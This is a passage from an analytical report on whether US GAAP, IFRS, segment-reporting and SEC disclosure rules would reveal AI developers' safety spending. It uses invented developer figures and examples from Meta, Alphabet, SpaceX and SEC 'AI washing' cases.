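| Depreciation | $0.7 billion | 0 |
| Other items, described in words | $4.7 billion | $200 million |
| Total | $7.0 billion | $430 million |

Suppose the developer ends all this safety work and moves the same people and rented machines to improving its model's coding. It also spends the money for outside safety testers on other contractors. Every figure in the second column stays the same. A salary is employee compensation whatever the employee works on, so more precise figures for pay or depreciation would not reveal the change.

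Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 employees to safety projects would be just as hard to see. If those employees were already researchers, the table would not change. If they came from sales, pay would rise under research and fall under sales, but a reader could not tell that safety was the reason. Compensation also includes share awards, so the figure could rise because the company granted its researchers more shares. The figure excludes people who are not legally employees, so if an outside firm employs the workers who rate a model's answers, their cost goes into other items.

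### Where rented computing goes

The five categories do not include computing, the largest cost at many AI developers. Where computing appears in the table depends on how the developer obtained it. If the developer owns its servers, their cost appears as depreciation. If it rents them, the accountants must first decide whether the contract contains a lease. Roughly, it does if the developer controls the use of particular machines for a period of time. If the cloud company can choose which machines to use, the contract is for a service.

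A service contract of this kind would go into other items. US GAAP splits leases into finance leases, which are close to purchases, and operating leases, which are more like ordinary rent. Deloitte explains that the amortisation of a finance lease goes under depreciation or intangible amortisation. The cost of an operating lease gets a separate line only if all of it falls within one caption. A developer that uses servers under operating leases for both research and customers would split the cost between two captions, so it would not have a separate line.

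Two developers could therefore run identical safety tests and publish quite different tables because one owns its chips and the other rents them. If a developer rents most of its computing, the largest amount in its research table may be explained only by a description, and "mainly cloud computing services" might be enough. Deloitte confirms that companies may add categories as long as they don't merge them with the required ones, so the developer could choose to report computing separately. Even that figure would combine training, safety tests and failed experiments.

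### Two parts of the rule that come closer to purpose

ASU 2024-03 requires every company to disclose one total that depends on what a cost is for, namely selling expenses. FASB let each company define the term. According to Deloitte, the company publishes its definition once a year. If it changes the definition, it must explain why and normally recalculate the earlier years shown for comparison.

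A published safety figure would need nearly the same arrangement. Selling expenses are also hard to define precisely (an engineer may spend half her week helping a salesperson), yet FASB still requires companies to disclose the total. It also allows reasonable estimates throughout the new disclosures, so a company need not trace every transaction. FASB could in principle require a safety total on the same terms. The important difference is that investors had asked for more detail about selling and administrative costs because it would help them forecast cash flows, and FASB would want to hear something similar about safety.

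The other part concerns shared projects. If a company reports research expense after subtracting a partner's reimbursement, it must either disclose the reimbursement or subtract it from the natural categories. In one of Deloitte's examples, a partner reimburses $7,000 of research cost, and the company shows that amount on its own line. If two AI developers jointly funded a safety laboratory and one of them ran it, the other's payment might appear in the table of the developer that ran it, provided the payment was material. That developer would have to state which natural categories the payment covered, such as pay and materials, but would not have to mention safety.

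### What IFRS 18 adds

Companies that use IFRS must apply a new standard, IFRS 18, for annual periods beginning on or after January 1, 2027. Under its general principle, companies group items that share characteristics and separate items that do not, if the separate information is material. These characteristics include a cost's nature and its function in the business. A split between safety research and other research fits this principle more easily than it fits the fixed American list.

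But management would still have to judge the split material, and an auditor would have trouble overturning that judgment. IFRS also requires companies to disclose any additional information that is relevant to understanding the accounts, a requirement the interpretations committee cited in a 2019 decision on cryptocurrencies that IASB reproduces. That requirement also depends on somebody first deciding that the information matters.

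IFRS 18 also has a fixed list for companies that present costs by function. They must disclose depreciation, amortisation, employee benefits, impairment losses and write-downs of inventory, and show how much of each is in each operating caption. Leases are simpler than under US GAAP, because a company that rents equipment under IFRS treats most leases alike and records depreciation, which is on the list. But this list, too, has no item for rented computing, so the cost of a cloud service that is not a lease isn't shown separately.

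IFRS 18 also sets rules for "management-defined performance measures". Companies often publish their own versions of profit, such as "adjusted operating profit", that leave out costs they consider unusual. The new rules require a company to disclose such a measure in a note if it is a subtotal of income and expenses that IFRS does not already specify, the company uses it in public communications outside the accounts, and it conveys management's view of some aspect of the whole company's performance. The note must explain the calculation and reconcile the measure to the closest IFRS total, and the auditor's opinion covers the note.

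A figure for safety spending fails the first condition because it contains only expenses, and the guidance in IFRS 18 excludes totals made up only of income or only of expenses. A developer could put "we spent $430 million on safety" in every press release without bringing the figure under these rules. The rules also would not cover a statement that safety took 6 percent of its research computing, since that is not an amount of income or expense.

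Suppose a developer reports an operating profit of $500 million but tells investors that it earned $930 million "before safety spending". Because the $930 million is a subtotal of income and expenses, the developer would have to explain it in the notes, with the $430 million difference as the reconciling item. The auditor would have to check the $430 million against the developer's explanation of how it calculated that amount. Publicizing a profit figure that excludes safety costs is the only case in which either set of new rules would require a safety cost to appear as a separate amount in audited notes. A developer can easily avoid the requirement by not publicizing such a figure.

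### How drug developers came to publish more

Drug developers are subject to the same single-total rule in ASC 730, but many tell investors what they spent on each drug because of pressure from the SEC. SEC rules require companies to explain significant changes in their results, including changes in research expense, in management's discussion and analysis. According to KPMG, SEC staff expect companies to break these explanations down, and in comment letters they commonly ask for research expense by product or programme, by internal and external spending, or by type of cost.

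Such a breakdown might look like this for an invented company with two drugs in trials:

| Research and development expense | Amount |
|---|---|
| Outside costs, drug A (late-stage trials) | $120 million |
| Outside costs, drug B (early trials) | $30 million |
| Outside costs, early research | $15 million |
| Employee pay, not allocated to drugs | $70 million |
| Laboratories and other shared costs, not allocated | $25 million |
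| Total | $260 million |

The table shows that most of the external spending is going to drug A, which neither ASC 730 nor the new split by natural category would reveal. It does not solve the problem of joint costs. The company includes the salary of a chemist who works on both drugs in the pay line and does not divide it between them. This is sensible, and an AI developer could do the same with the cost of a training run that serves both safety and usefulness.

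Drug companies can produce these figures because a contractor that runs a trial of a drug bills for that drug. KPMG describes how a company must estimate, at the end of each period, the services that contractors have provided to each patient at each clinical site, so that it records the right expense. Companies therefore already need much of the record-keeping for a breakdown by drug. The breakdown is also useful to investors, since a company's value may depend on whether a particular drug works.

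SEC staff could not use the same wording for an AI developer as for a drug company. A breakdown by model, the closest equivalent to a drug, would combine each model's safety testing with the rest of its development, and a breakdown by type of cost would show only pay and computing. Staff would have to ask for research expense by activity, perhaps with one line for dedicated safety research and evaluations, one for training runs with mixed purposes and one for other research. They would also need the developer to explain what each line included.

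To answer, the developer would need records. It would have to label its computing jobs, much as Dean and Larsen propose, and have staff record their time or at least their teams. Without such records, it could reply that it doesn't track costs that way. That reply would be less convincing if the company had published safety percentages or its chief executive reviewed a safety budget. Such a review also matters under the rules on segments.

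SEC staff would also need a financial reason to ask about safety spending, which could arise if the spending grew enough to affect results. A listed company might have to explain a change like OpenAI's 20 percent compute overhead for monitoring if it raised total costs noticeably. A steady safety budget of 4 percent would give the staff much less reason to ask, however important it was to the public. The company's answer would normally appear in management's discussion, outside the audited accounts.

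## Segment reporting

A company with several businesses must divide its results among them in a note to its accounts. ASC 280 (US GAAP) and IFRS 8 (international standards) govern that note. Their tests are nearly identical because the IASB modelled IFRS 8 on the American rule. Both use a "management approach", under which the company reports the same segments that its top decision maker uses to run it. A safety cost that the rules on research costs leave inside a larger total could therefore still appear in the audited notes if the chief executive regularly receives the figure.

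### From a business unit to a reported segment

A unit has to pass five tests. First, it must engage in business activities from which it may earn revenue and incur expenses. Sales to other parts of the same company count as revenue. Under IFRS 8, a start-up operation can qualify before it has earned any revenue.

Second, the chief operating decision maker must regularly review the unit's results to allocate resources to it and judge its performance. AASB's *Operating segments*, the Australian version of IFRS 8, explains that this term refers to a function rather than a particular job title. The decision maker is often the chief executive but can be a committee. Third, separate financial information about the unit must exist, which usually means some measure of its profit or loss.

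Any unit that passes the first three steps is an operating segment. In the fourth step, the company may combine operating segments that have similar long-run economics, products, production methods, customers, distribution and regulation. For example, a developer might combine two chatbot subscription businesses in different countries, but it would struggle to combine either with a chip business.

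In the last step, the company checks the size of each segment. It must report a segment separately if the segment has at least 10 percent of the combined revenue or assets of all segments. It must also do so if the segment's profit or loss is at least 10 percent of the combined profits of the profitable segments or the combined losses of the others, whichever is larger. Together, the reported segments must account for at least 75 percent of the company's revenue from outside customers.

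Companies can combine smaller segments into one line. Alphabet, Google's parent company, does this with Other Bets, which the company's *FAQs and General Information* describes as several operating segments that are not individually material, including the robotaxi company Waymo and the drone company Wing. Other Bets lost $2.0 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026). Readers can't tell from those figures how much of the loss was Waymo's.

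### A safety division with and without customers

Suppose the invented developer from earlier sections, with $10 billion of costs and a $500 million operating profit, puts its $430 million of dedicated safety work into one division. The division has its own head and accounts, and the chief executive reviews its results every month. The division would easily pass the second and third steps, but it would probably fail the first because it has no customers. Under both standards, a corporate headquarters or functional department that earns no revenue, or only incidental revenue, is not an operating segment. A safety division that serves the company's own products is much like a legal department.

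The exception for start-ups applies only if the division expects to sell something, such as licenses for its monitoring software to other developers. It would not cover a team that studies whether future models might deceive their users, because such a team does not expect to sell anything.

The developer could also have the division bill the product teams for each model it tests, since internal sales count as revenue. If the division negotiated its prices and the chief executive judged it on the resulting profit, the division would look like an in-house supplier, which can be a segment. But if the bills only spread the division's costs across the company, an auditor could reasonably treat the division as a department rather than a segment.

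Now suppose the division sells $20 million of evaluations to governments and the company treats this as a real business. The division's revenue is 0.2 percent of the company's $10.5 billion, far below the 10 percent threshold. But it loses $410 million, while the rest of the company earns $910 million. The threshold for profit or loss is 10 percent of those earnings, or $91 million, which the division easily exceeds. A unit with almost no revenue can therefore pass the 10 percent tests easily because of its losses, once it counts as a business.

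Meta's Reality Labs, which makes headsets and AI glasses, is an example of this pattern. It had $443 million of revenue and an operating loss of $4.13 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to KultureGeek's *Meta Quest* (2026). That revenue was about 0.7 percent of the company's total. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports a profit of $17.1 billion for Meta's other segment, Family of Apps, so the Reality Labs loss was about 24 percent of that profit.

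Because Reality Labs is a segment, readers can add its revenue to its loss to work out that it cost about $4.6 billion to run for the quarter. Its losses also come up whenever Meta reports results. In October, Meta (2026) forecast a loss of $18 billion to $19 billion for the year, and Mark Zuckerberg told analysts he expected the unit to move toward profitability, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*. Investors would get no such figure for a safety division that had the same costs but nothing to sell.

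### The expense lines that ASU 2023-07 added

The US segment rules date from 1997 and changed little for a quarter of a century, although investors repeatedly asked for more detail, according to PwC. FASB responded in November 2023 with ASU 2023-07, which took effect for financial years beginning after December 15, 2023. The update matters for safety spending because it requires companies to disclose certain costs within a segment, and these can include the costs of a department that is not itself a segment.

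RSM's *Expanded Reportable Segment Disclosures* calls this requirement the "significant expense principle". A company must disclose a category of expense, with its amount, if it meets three conditions:

- The company regularly provides the expense to the chief operating decision maker.
- The expense is included in the segment's reported profit or loss.
- The expense is significant to the segment.

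The company must also give the total of the segment's remaining costs and describe what they include. According to BDO's *FASB Updates Segment Reporting Disclosures*, the company must state the decision maker's title and position and explain how that person uses the profit measure to allocate resources.

EY's *FASB requires public entities to disclose significant segment expenses* (2023) confirms that companies with a single segment must make all these disclosures. This matters for AI developers because a company whose whole business is one family of models may well have only one segment. BDO explains that such a company must report the profit measure closest to US GAAP among those its decision maker uses. That measure is usually operating profit or net income for the whole company, which already includes every safety cost the company expenses, so the second condition is met.

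The invented developer would then have to publish its $430 million if its chief executive regularly received the figure and the company judged it significant. FASB set no percentage for "significant". The amount is only 4.3 percent of total costs but 86 percent of operating profit, so the developer would have difficulty dismissing it. The figure would appear in the audited notes of its annual report. (Quarterly reports carry segment notes too, but auditors only review those, which is less work than an audit.)

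ASU 2023-07 also doesn't require companies to settle what counts as a safety cost, because each company uses whatever category its decision maker receives. If the chief executive receives a safety figure of $1.35 billion that includes half of post-training, the company discloses that figure in the note. The auditor can compare it with the internal report and the ledger, but has no outside definition to test it against. FASB expressly required companies to publish their definition of selling expenses but did not do the same here, so a line called "safety" might come with little explanation.

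The result depends heavily on how the company designs its internal reports:

| What the chief executive receives | Likely result for a single-segment developer |
|---|---|
| A monthly profit report with a $430 million safety line | A safety line in the note, if the company judges it significant |
| Total costs, with "safety: 4.3 percent" beside them | The same, because the ASU also covers amounts that are easy to compute from regular reports |
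| A $7 billion research line and a count of safety staff | A research line with no safety figure |
| A safety budget once a year, at a planning meeting | Arguable, since it depends on whether once a year is "regularly" |
| No safety costs, because the report goes to the head of research | No safety figure |

IFRS 8 has no equivalent principle. It lists specific items, such as depreciation and interest, that a company must disclose for each segment if the decision maker receives them or if they are part of the profit measure. The list includes material items of expense. In 2024 the committee that interprets IFRS made clear that these need not be unusual or one-off, so a large safety cost could qualify if the company judged it material.

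### Alphabet's costs outside every segment

A company with several segments can also have costs that belong to none of them. In a worked example from the guidance to IFRS 8, which the AASB reproduces, the segments earn 3,970 units of currency, and the company subtracts 750 for "other corporate expenses" as a single line when calculating its total profit. That line could include the cost of a safety department without showing it separately.

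Alphabet treats much of its AI research this way. Its report for the second quarter of 2026 (Alphabet, 2026) lists three segments (Google Services, Google Cloud and Other Bets) and a separate line called "Alphabet-level activities", which lost $5.8 billion, up from $3.4 billion a year earlier. The half-year loss was $11.2 billion. The line includes certain shared AI research, including the pay and computing costs of developing Alphabet's general AI models. It also includes philanthropy, head-office finance and legal costs, and certain fines, so a large fine could raise the loss as much as a new laboratory would.

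This line presumably includes safety research on Gemini, Alphabet's main family of models, although some safety costs may fall within the segments, such as screening requests from cloud customers. Alphabet names its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as the decision maker and says that he uses the segments' operating income to allocate resources. Even if he also received a detailed monthly report on safety spending within general model research, ASU 2023-07 would not require Alphabet to disclose that spending, because no segment's profit includes the cost of that research.

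Unlike Alphabet, Meta assigns all its operating costs to its segments. The results of its two segments add up exactly to the company's operating profit of $12.99 billion for the third quarter. If Zuckerberg regularly received a significant safety figure, Meta would have a harder time leaving it out of the note than Alphabet would, even if the two companies did identical safety work.

Another rule might apply to Alphabet's line. When a company reconciles segment profit to total profit, it must separately identify significant reconciling items. SEC staff could ask whether AI research and corporate costs are so different that each should have its own line. But separating safety research from other AI research would be a further step, and Alphabet could reply that the amount isn't significant beside a quarterly operating profit of $40.8 billion.

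Even within the segments, Alphabet publishes little detail about costs. It reports employee compensation for Google Services and Google Cloud and groups the rest under "other costs and expenses", which includes advertising, legal matters and technical infrastructure. For Google Services, these other costs were $42.7 billion in the quarter, or 78 percent of the segment's costs. Companies can apparently comply with ASU 2023-07 by disclosing a single category of expense, and Alphabet chose employee compensation, a natural expense category.

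### Changing what the chief executive reads

A developer that wants to keep its safety costs private can change its internal reports. It could combine safety with other research before the figures reach the chief executive, or report safety staff and computing hours without prices. It could also send the detailed costs to a board safety committee, as long as the committee doesn't act as the decision maker. None of this would break the segment rules if the company really worked that way. But the person who decides how much to spend on safety would know less about what the company already spends.

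A company with several segments could instead move safety costs out of segment profit. BDO notes that companies must disclose changes in how they allocate central expenses, along with any effect on segment profit, so readers might notice a large change. If the company had kept these costs outside its segments from the start, it would have no change to disclose.

SEC staff can test whether the note matches how the company works. They review filings and send comment letters, which the SEC later publishes with the company's replies. They can ask for copies of the reports the chief executive receives, an organisation chart, an account of how the company sets budgets, and the measures that determine executives' bonuses. They have also said that the regular reporting package isn't conclusive, so they could also consider safety costs that the chief executive gets in a separate monthly memo. The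 staff can ask the company to change its later filings or, for a material error, to correct earlier ones. The segment rules have no general exemption for information that a company considers useful to its competitors.

Public statements would give the staff a reason to ask whether a chief executive receives figures on safety spending. According to Deloitte's *Segments*, a company's segments should help it describe itself consistently in its annual report, earnings releases, investor presentations and website. A chief executive who tells investors that he reviews safety spending every month would find it awkward to say in reply to a comment letter that he never receives the figure. Amodei's announcement that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects is weaker evidence. It suggests that he sees staffing numbers, but a company can move people without giving its chief executive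 regular figures on their cost.

The staff can't go further, because they can't make a company produce an internal report that its chief executive doesn't want. If the developer tracks only total research expense, it can answer the staff fully by saying so. A company that discloses no significant expenses must explain in its note what expense information the chief executive uses, but a developer that discloses a research total doesn't have to.

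### What the management approach gains and loses

Standard-setters chose the management approach partly because companies already have the figures, so reporting them costs little. It also lets investors see the company much as its executives do. Companies find it harder to mislead investors when they have to report the same numbers they use to run the business. Most of the academic research reviewed in the IASB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS 8 Operating Segments* found that the American rule had produced more useful information than the rule it replaced.

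The same document includes dissents from two IASB members, who voted against IFRS 8 in part because it doesn't define the profit measure that companies must report. Each company can choose its own, so two companies' "segment profit" figures may include different costs. The objection would apply more strongly to a safety line, since most managers roughly agree on what profit is but agree less on what counts as safety spending.

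SpaceX shows how much the choice of segments can hide. It absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 and built its AI segment on that business, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The segment also contains the social network X and a large data-centre business. According to The Primer Desk, a website that analyses company filings, the chief executive is the decision maker named in SpaceX's segment note and judges three units on their income from operations.

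In the third quarter the segment, now called Super Intelligence, had revenue of $7.56 billion, up from $813 million a year earlier, and capital spending of $16.4 billion (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026). Most of the revenue came from renting computing capacity to developers such as Anthropic and Google (Sriram, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, 2026), and only $538 million came from advertising. In the previous quarter, the segment had an operating loss of $1.3 billion, according to ICTbusiness.

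SpaceX now publishes quarterly figures for a segment that includes a formerly private AI developer, but investors can't use them to work out what Grok's safety testing costs. The segment's costs combine the testers' pay with the pay of X's advertising staff and the depreciation of computers that SpaceX rents to its competitors. If Anthropic runs safety research on some of those computers, SpaceX records their depreciation in its AI segment, while Anthropic records the rent as a research expense. Dividing a safety figure for Grok by the segment's total costs would therefore give a nearly meaningless percentage.

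Ranking developers by their safety lines would also give odd results under the management approach. Suppose two developers each spend $430 million on the same work, but one chief executive asks for the cost every month and the other never does. Only the first developer might have to publish the cost, and investors might then ask why it spends so much. If a developer has no safety line, readers can't tell whether it considers the cost insignificant or doesn't report it to its chief executive.

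ASC 280 requires some information about the whole company regardless of how executives run it. Deloitte explains that these entity-wide disclosures are meant to ensure some comparability. They cover revenue by product and by country, certain long-lived assets by country, and reliance on large customers. None of them breaks down expenses, so FASB would have to add and define a new kind of item before the disclosures could make safety spending comparable.

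## Disclosure outside the audited statements, and liability for it

Along with its accounts, a US public company must publish a narrative about its business, results and risks. Most of the rules for this narrative are in Regulation S-K, which has been the SEC's central collection of such requirements since 1982, according to *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). Three items in the regulation could lead a company to disclose a safety cost even if its chief executive never receives a safety figure: Item 303 (management's discussion and analysis), Item 101 (the description of the business) and Item 105 (risk factors). All three depend heavily on what is material.

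### Changes in cost, regulation, staff and risk

Under Item 303, management explains why results changed from one period to the next. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*, a staff guide, says the required disclosures include any significant components of expense that readers need to understand the results. The SEC revised Item 303 in 2021. According to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, companies must now give the reasons for material changes in a line item, including changes that offset one another within it.

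This requirement covers a case that FASB's new expense table would miss, in which the invented developer moves the people and machines behind its $430 million of dedicated safety work to coding. Its research expense would still be $7 billion, but safety spending would have fallen, and coding spending risen, by about 6 percent of that total. Management would have to explain the shift if it was material, but could well argue that it wasn't because profit had not changed.

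Deloitte's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* explains that Item 303 also requires companies to disclose known trends, events or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect. Suppose the developer decides in December to run new safety monitors that will add $300 million a year to its computing bill. The cost isn't in that year's accounts, but management would have trouble leaving it out of the discussion because it equals more than half of the developer's $500 million operating profit.

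Item 101 requires a company to describe the material effects that complying with government regulation may have on its capital spending, earnings and competitive position. It specifically includes material spending on environmental control facilities, so a manufacturer that installs filters to meet a pollution limit may have to publish an estimate of the cost. Item 101 has no equivalent provision for AI safety. A developer would also report only the cost of complying with the law. If California's SB 53 costs it $30 million a year in paperwork and incident reporting, and it spends $430 million on safety voluntarily, it would have to disclose at most the $30 million, which might not be material.

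Item 101 also requires a company to describe its "human capital", if the information is material, including the number of employees and any workforce measures or objectives that management focuses on in running the business. A developer whose executives run the business using a target for safety staff might have to disclose the target. But the SEC did not define "human capital", and a company can satisfy the item with a headcount and a few paragraphs on recruitment.

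Under Item 105, a company must discuss the material factors that make its shares risky, but it doesn't have to quantify them. It risks liability if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges that it had done this. For more than two years, its filings had warned that outsiders might misuse users' data, although the company knew that a developer had already passed such data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. An AI developer that writes "our safeguards may fail" after a serious failure takes the same risk. To correct that sentence, it would have to disclose the failure, but not how much it spends on safety.

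### One sentence under the 2020 guidance

*Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis* (2020) sets out the SEC's further expectations for a company that volunteers a figure in management's discussion. The guidance covers financial and non-financial metrics, and its examples include revenue per user, employee turnover, energy use and the number of data breaches. The SEC generally expects the company to define the metric and explain how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors and how management uses it. The company should also consider whether readers need to know about any estimates or assumptions behind the metric.

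Suppose the invented developer writes in its annual report: "In 2027 we spent $1.35 billion on safety, 42 percent more than in 2026." It reached the 2026 total of $950 million by counting a tenth of its post-training costs as safety spending, and the 2027 total by counting half of them. Its actual spending was the same in both years.

The sentence falls short of nearly all of these expectations. It doesn't define safety or explain that $500 million of the total is an estimated share of a joint cost. It also hides a change of method. When a company changes how it calculates a metric, the SEC expects it to consider disclosing the differences, the reasons and the effects, to the extent material, and whether to recalculate earlier figures. A version that followed the guidance could read:

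> "Safety spending was $1.35 billion in both 2027 and 2026. We count $430 million for staff, computing and evaluations used only for safety, $120 million for misuse classifiers, $300 million for information security and half of our $1 billion post-training cost. Last year we reported $950 million because we counted a tenth of post-training. We changed the share because we now estimate it from reviewers' time. Management uses the figure to set the annual safety budget, and we publish it so that investors can follow that budget."

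The 42 percent increase has disappeared. A reader who thinks half of post-training is too much can also subtract it.

The guidance also reminds companies that they need controls and procedures to keep material metrics accurate and consistent. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the company's disclosure controls, so someone in finance would want to see the basis for the $1.35 billion figure.

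How the company presents the number determines which other rules apply. The SEC treats subsets of line items in the accounts as part of GAAP, so a straightforward portion of research expense would probably need no reconciliation. It treats employee numbers as operating statistics, and would probably treat a share of computing hours the same way. "Operating profit before safety spending" would be a non-GAAP measure, which the company would have to reconcile to the closest GAAP figure. Adding forgone revenue from a delayed launch to the $1.35 billion would also make that number a non-GAAP measure.

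The guidance applies to management's discussion, so a company might try to avoid it by giving the number only on calls with investors. SEC staff watch for this. In a letter that JD Supra reproduces, they told News Corporation that they had noticed metrics such as unique users in its quarterly earnings calls. They said that if management used these metrics to run the business, the company should consider discussing them in its filing or explain why that wasn't necessary. News Corporation agreed to revise its future filings.

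### Meta's $13 billion and $20 billion

Meta (Facebook until October 2021) has for years published figures for its total spending on safety. These figures cover social media rather than advanced AI, and most appeared outside its annual reports.

| Date | What the company said | Where |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | More than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016, and 40,000 people working on them | A post on its corporate news site |
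| October 2021 | On track for more than $5 billion in 2021 | Statements around its quarterly results |
| November 2023 | More than $20 billion since 2016 | A news-site post about the 2024 elections |
| January 2024 | More than $20 billion since 2016, including about $5 billion in the last year | Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to a Senate committee |

The posts described the spending as investment in "teams and technology". They didn't explain whether this included protecting Meta's offices and servers, or how the company divided the cost of an engineer who worked on both ranking posts and removing harmful ones. The 40,000 people included contractors who review content, so dividing that number by Meta's number of employees would give a meaningless share.

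Readers can't work out Meta's yearly spending by subtracting one published cumulative total from another. Between September 2021 and January 2024, the total rose by $7 billion, but at $5 billion a year Meta would have spent nearly $12 billion over those 28 months. The figures don't contradict each other, because each was given as "more than" a round number.

The annual figures are more useful than the cumulative totals, which rise with any new spending. Meta's total costs and expenses were about $71 billion in 2021 and $88 billion in 2023, so $5 billion was about 7 percent of the total in 2021 and 6 percent in 2023. Safety spending seems to have stayed roughly level while the company grew.

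Meta's annual reports from this period discuss investment in safety and security in general terms, but they don't appear to include these totals. Meta therefore never had to define the totals, explain how it calculated them or compare them with earlier years, as the SEC expects for a metric in management's discussion. SEC staff could have asked Meta the question they asked News Corporation, and Meta would then have had to decide whether the $5 billion was a number its managers used or one its communications staff had assembled.

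### Whether a reasonable investor would care

Each of these duties depends on materiality. In *TSC v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, disclosing it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The Court extended this test to securities fraud in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), which concerned a company that had denied being in merger talks. Under *Basic*, the materiality of an event that may or may not happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude.

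Companies and auditors often treated accounting errors under 5 percent as immaterial. In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 (SAB 99), issued in 1999, SEC staff objected to relying on that rule alone. A small error can be material if, for instance, it hides a broken loan condition or helps executives earn a bonus. If a developer paid executives bonuses for reaching a safety-spending target, a slight overstatement that brought reported spending up to the target could be material.

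One argument against treating a safety share as material is that investors already see the developer's total costs, and $430 million reduces profit by the same amount whether it pays for safety or coding. The share also depends on a contestable definition, and it is a poor guide to risk, as Anthropic's $18,000 research project showed. Atkins, drawing on *TSC*, argues more broadly for restraint because companies that must disclose too much bury investors in trivial information.

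The opposing case relies on *Basic*. Suppose the developer faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost it $100 billion, which is an expected loss of $100 million a year. If ending its safety work doubled that chance, the expected loss would rise by $100 million, a fifth of its operating profit. Customers such as banks may also choose a supplier partly because they think it is careful. A developer that tells investors its reputation for safety wins business can hardly claim that investors have no interest in the work that supports that reputation.

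The weak point is the word "doubled", because nobody knows how much a given cut in spending changes the chance of an accident. Without some estimate of that, investors can infer little about future losses from the spending figure. A steady share of about 4 percent is therefore probably immaterial for most developers, but a sudden change may be material. Facebook announced in November 2017 that it was investing so much in security that it would hurt profitability. The following July, its shares fell 19 percent in a day after it forecast slower revenue growth and lower margins. Investors clearly cared about the margins, but the fall doesn't show how much they cared about safety and security spending alone, because that was one of several expenses Facebook blamed.

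A false figure can also be material even if the true one would not have been. If the developer claims to spend 13.5 percent of its costs on dedicated safety work but its ledger supports only 4.3 percent, raising spending to the claimed share would cost another $920 million a year, almost twice its operating profit. The discrepancy would also bear on whether investors can trust its management.

### Fraud, silence and half-truths

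Rule 10b-5 is the SEC's general rule against securities fraud. In connection with buying or selling securities, it prohibits untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make a company's statements misleading. It applies to private companies that sell shares as well as to listed ones. It also covers informal statements, so a blog post or interview can lead to liability if investors would reasonably rely on it.

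Investors who sue must show that the company acted with intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessly. They must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. For shares that trade in an efficient market, *Basic* lets courts presume reliance, on the theory that the price reflects public statements. The SEC has to prove intent under Rule 10b-5 but not reliance or loss, and other provisions let it bring some cases for negligence.

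For years, courts disagreed about whether investors could sue a company for fraud when it left out something Item 303 required. Item 303 itself gives investors no right to sue, as the American Bar Association notes, so they sued under Rule 10b-5 instead. In January 2015, a federal appeals court in New York accepted that such an omission could support a fraud claim, according to Benesch's *Omissions Regarding "Known Trends" in a 10-Q Report* (2015). The Supreme Court agreed to decide the question in a case involving the contractor Leidos, previewed in Bloomberg Law's *When Rules Collide* (2017), but the parties settled before it ruled.

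In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), investors sued Macquarie for not discussing a new international shipping rule in its filings. The rule was about to make a high-sulphur fuel oil that a Macquarie subsidiary stored much less useful. Macquarie's shares fell about 41 percent when it later announced a drop in storage business. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that "pure omissions" cannot support a claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, but half-truths can. In the Court's example, a child who eats a whole cake and doesn't mention it has made a pure omission, while one who tells his parents that he had dessert has told a half-truth.

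If a developer publishes nothing about its safety spending, shareholders can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) for that silence alone, even if Item 303 required the developer to disclose a $300 million increase. The SEC could still act. If a developer writes "we spent $1.35 billion on safety" and investors would take this to mean dedicated safety work, the statement could be misleading, even if literally defensible, unless the developer also discloses that the total includes a $500 million share of post-training costs.

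This gives developers' lawyers a reason to prefer vagueness. Courts usually dismiss claims over phrases like "we take safety seriously" because no reasonable investor relies on them. A precise number exposes the company to more legal risk, and publishing the definition alongside it removes much of that risk. Saying nothing is cheaper still. (An omission from a share-offering document is subject to stricter rules.)

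*Omnicare* (2015) sets a separate rule for opinions. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that an opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion, if the opinion contains a false fact, or if leaving out facts about the opinion's basis makes the statement misleading. The case concerned an offering document, but several appeals courts have applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

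Anthropic's description of its 6 percent compute figure as conservative is partly an opinion of this kind. Anthropic also explained that it counted ties as capability work, which helps readers judge the description. Suppose another company called its figure conservative while knowing that it had picked an unusually safety-heavy week. Even if it sincerely believed its counting rule was strict, it could still mislead readers by leaving out how it chose the week.

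Congress created a safe harbour for forecasts in 1995. In private lawsuits, it protects a listed company that identifies a statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could change the outcome. Even without warnings, investors must prove that whoever made the forecast actually knew it was false. The safe harbour doesn't cover SEC cases, initial public offerings or companies that don't yet report to the SEC.

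"We expect to spend $2 billion on safety next year" could therefore qualify if the warnings were specific, but "We have set aside $2 billion for safety" could not, because it is a claim about the present. Developers often mix the two kinds of claim. For example, Amodei's statement that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects describes something under way as well as a plan.

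### SEC cases over false AI claims

The SEC has already brought cases against companies and founders for exaggerating their use of AI, often called "AI washing". The four cases below concern claims about what a product did, not about spending.

| Case | Claim to clients or investors | What the SEC alleged or found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | It used clients' data in machine learning to guide investments | It had not developed that capability | $225,000 penalty |
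| Global Predictions, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not substantiate the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation, January 2025 | Its system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders still needed human help | No penalty, given its finances and cooperation |
| Founder of Nate, April 2025 | Its shopping app completed purchases using AI | Contract workers completed them by hand | Civil suit, with parallel criminal charges |

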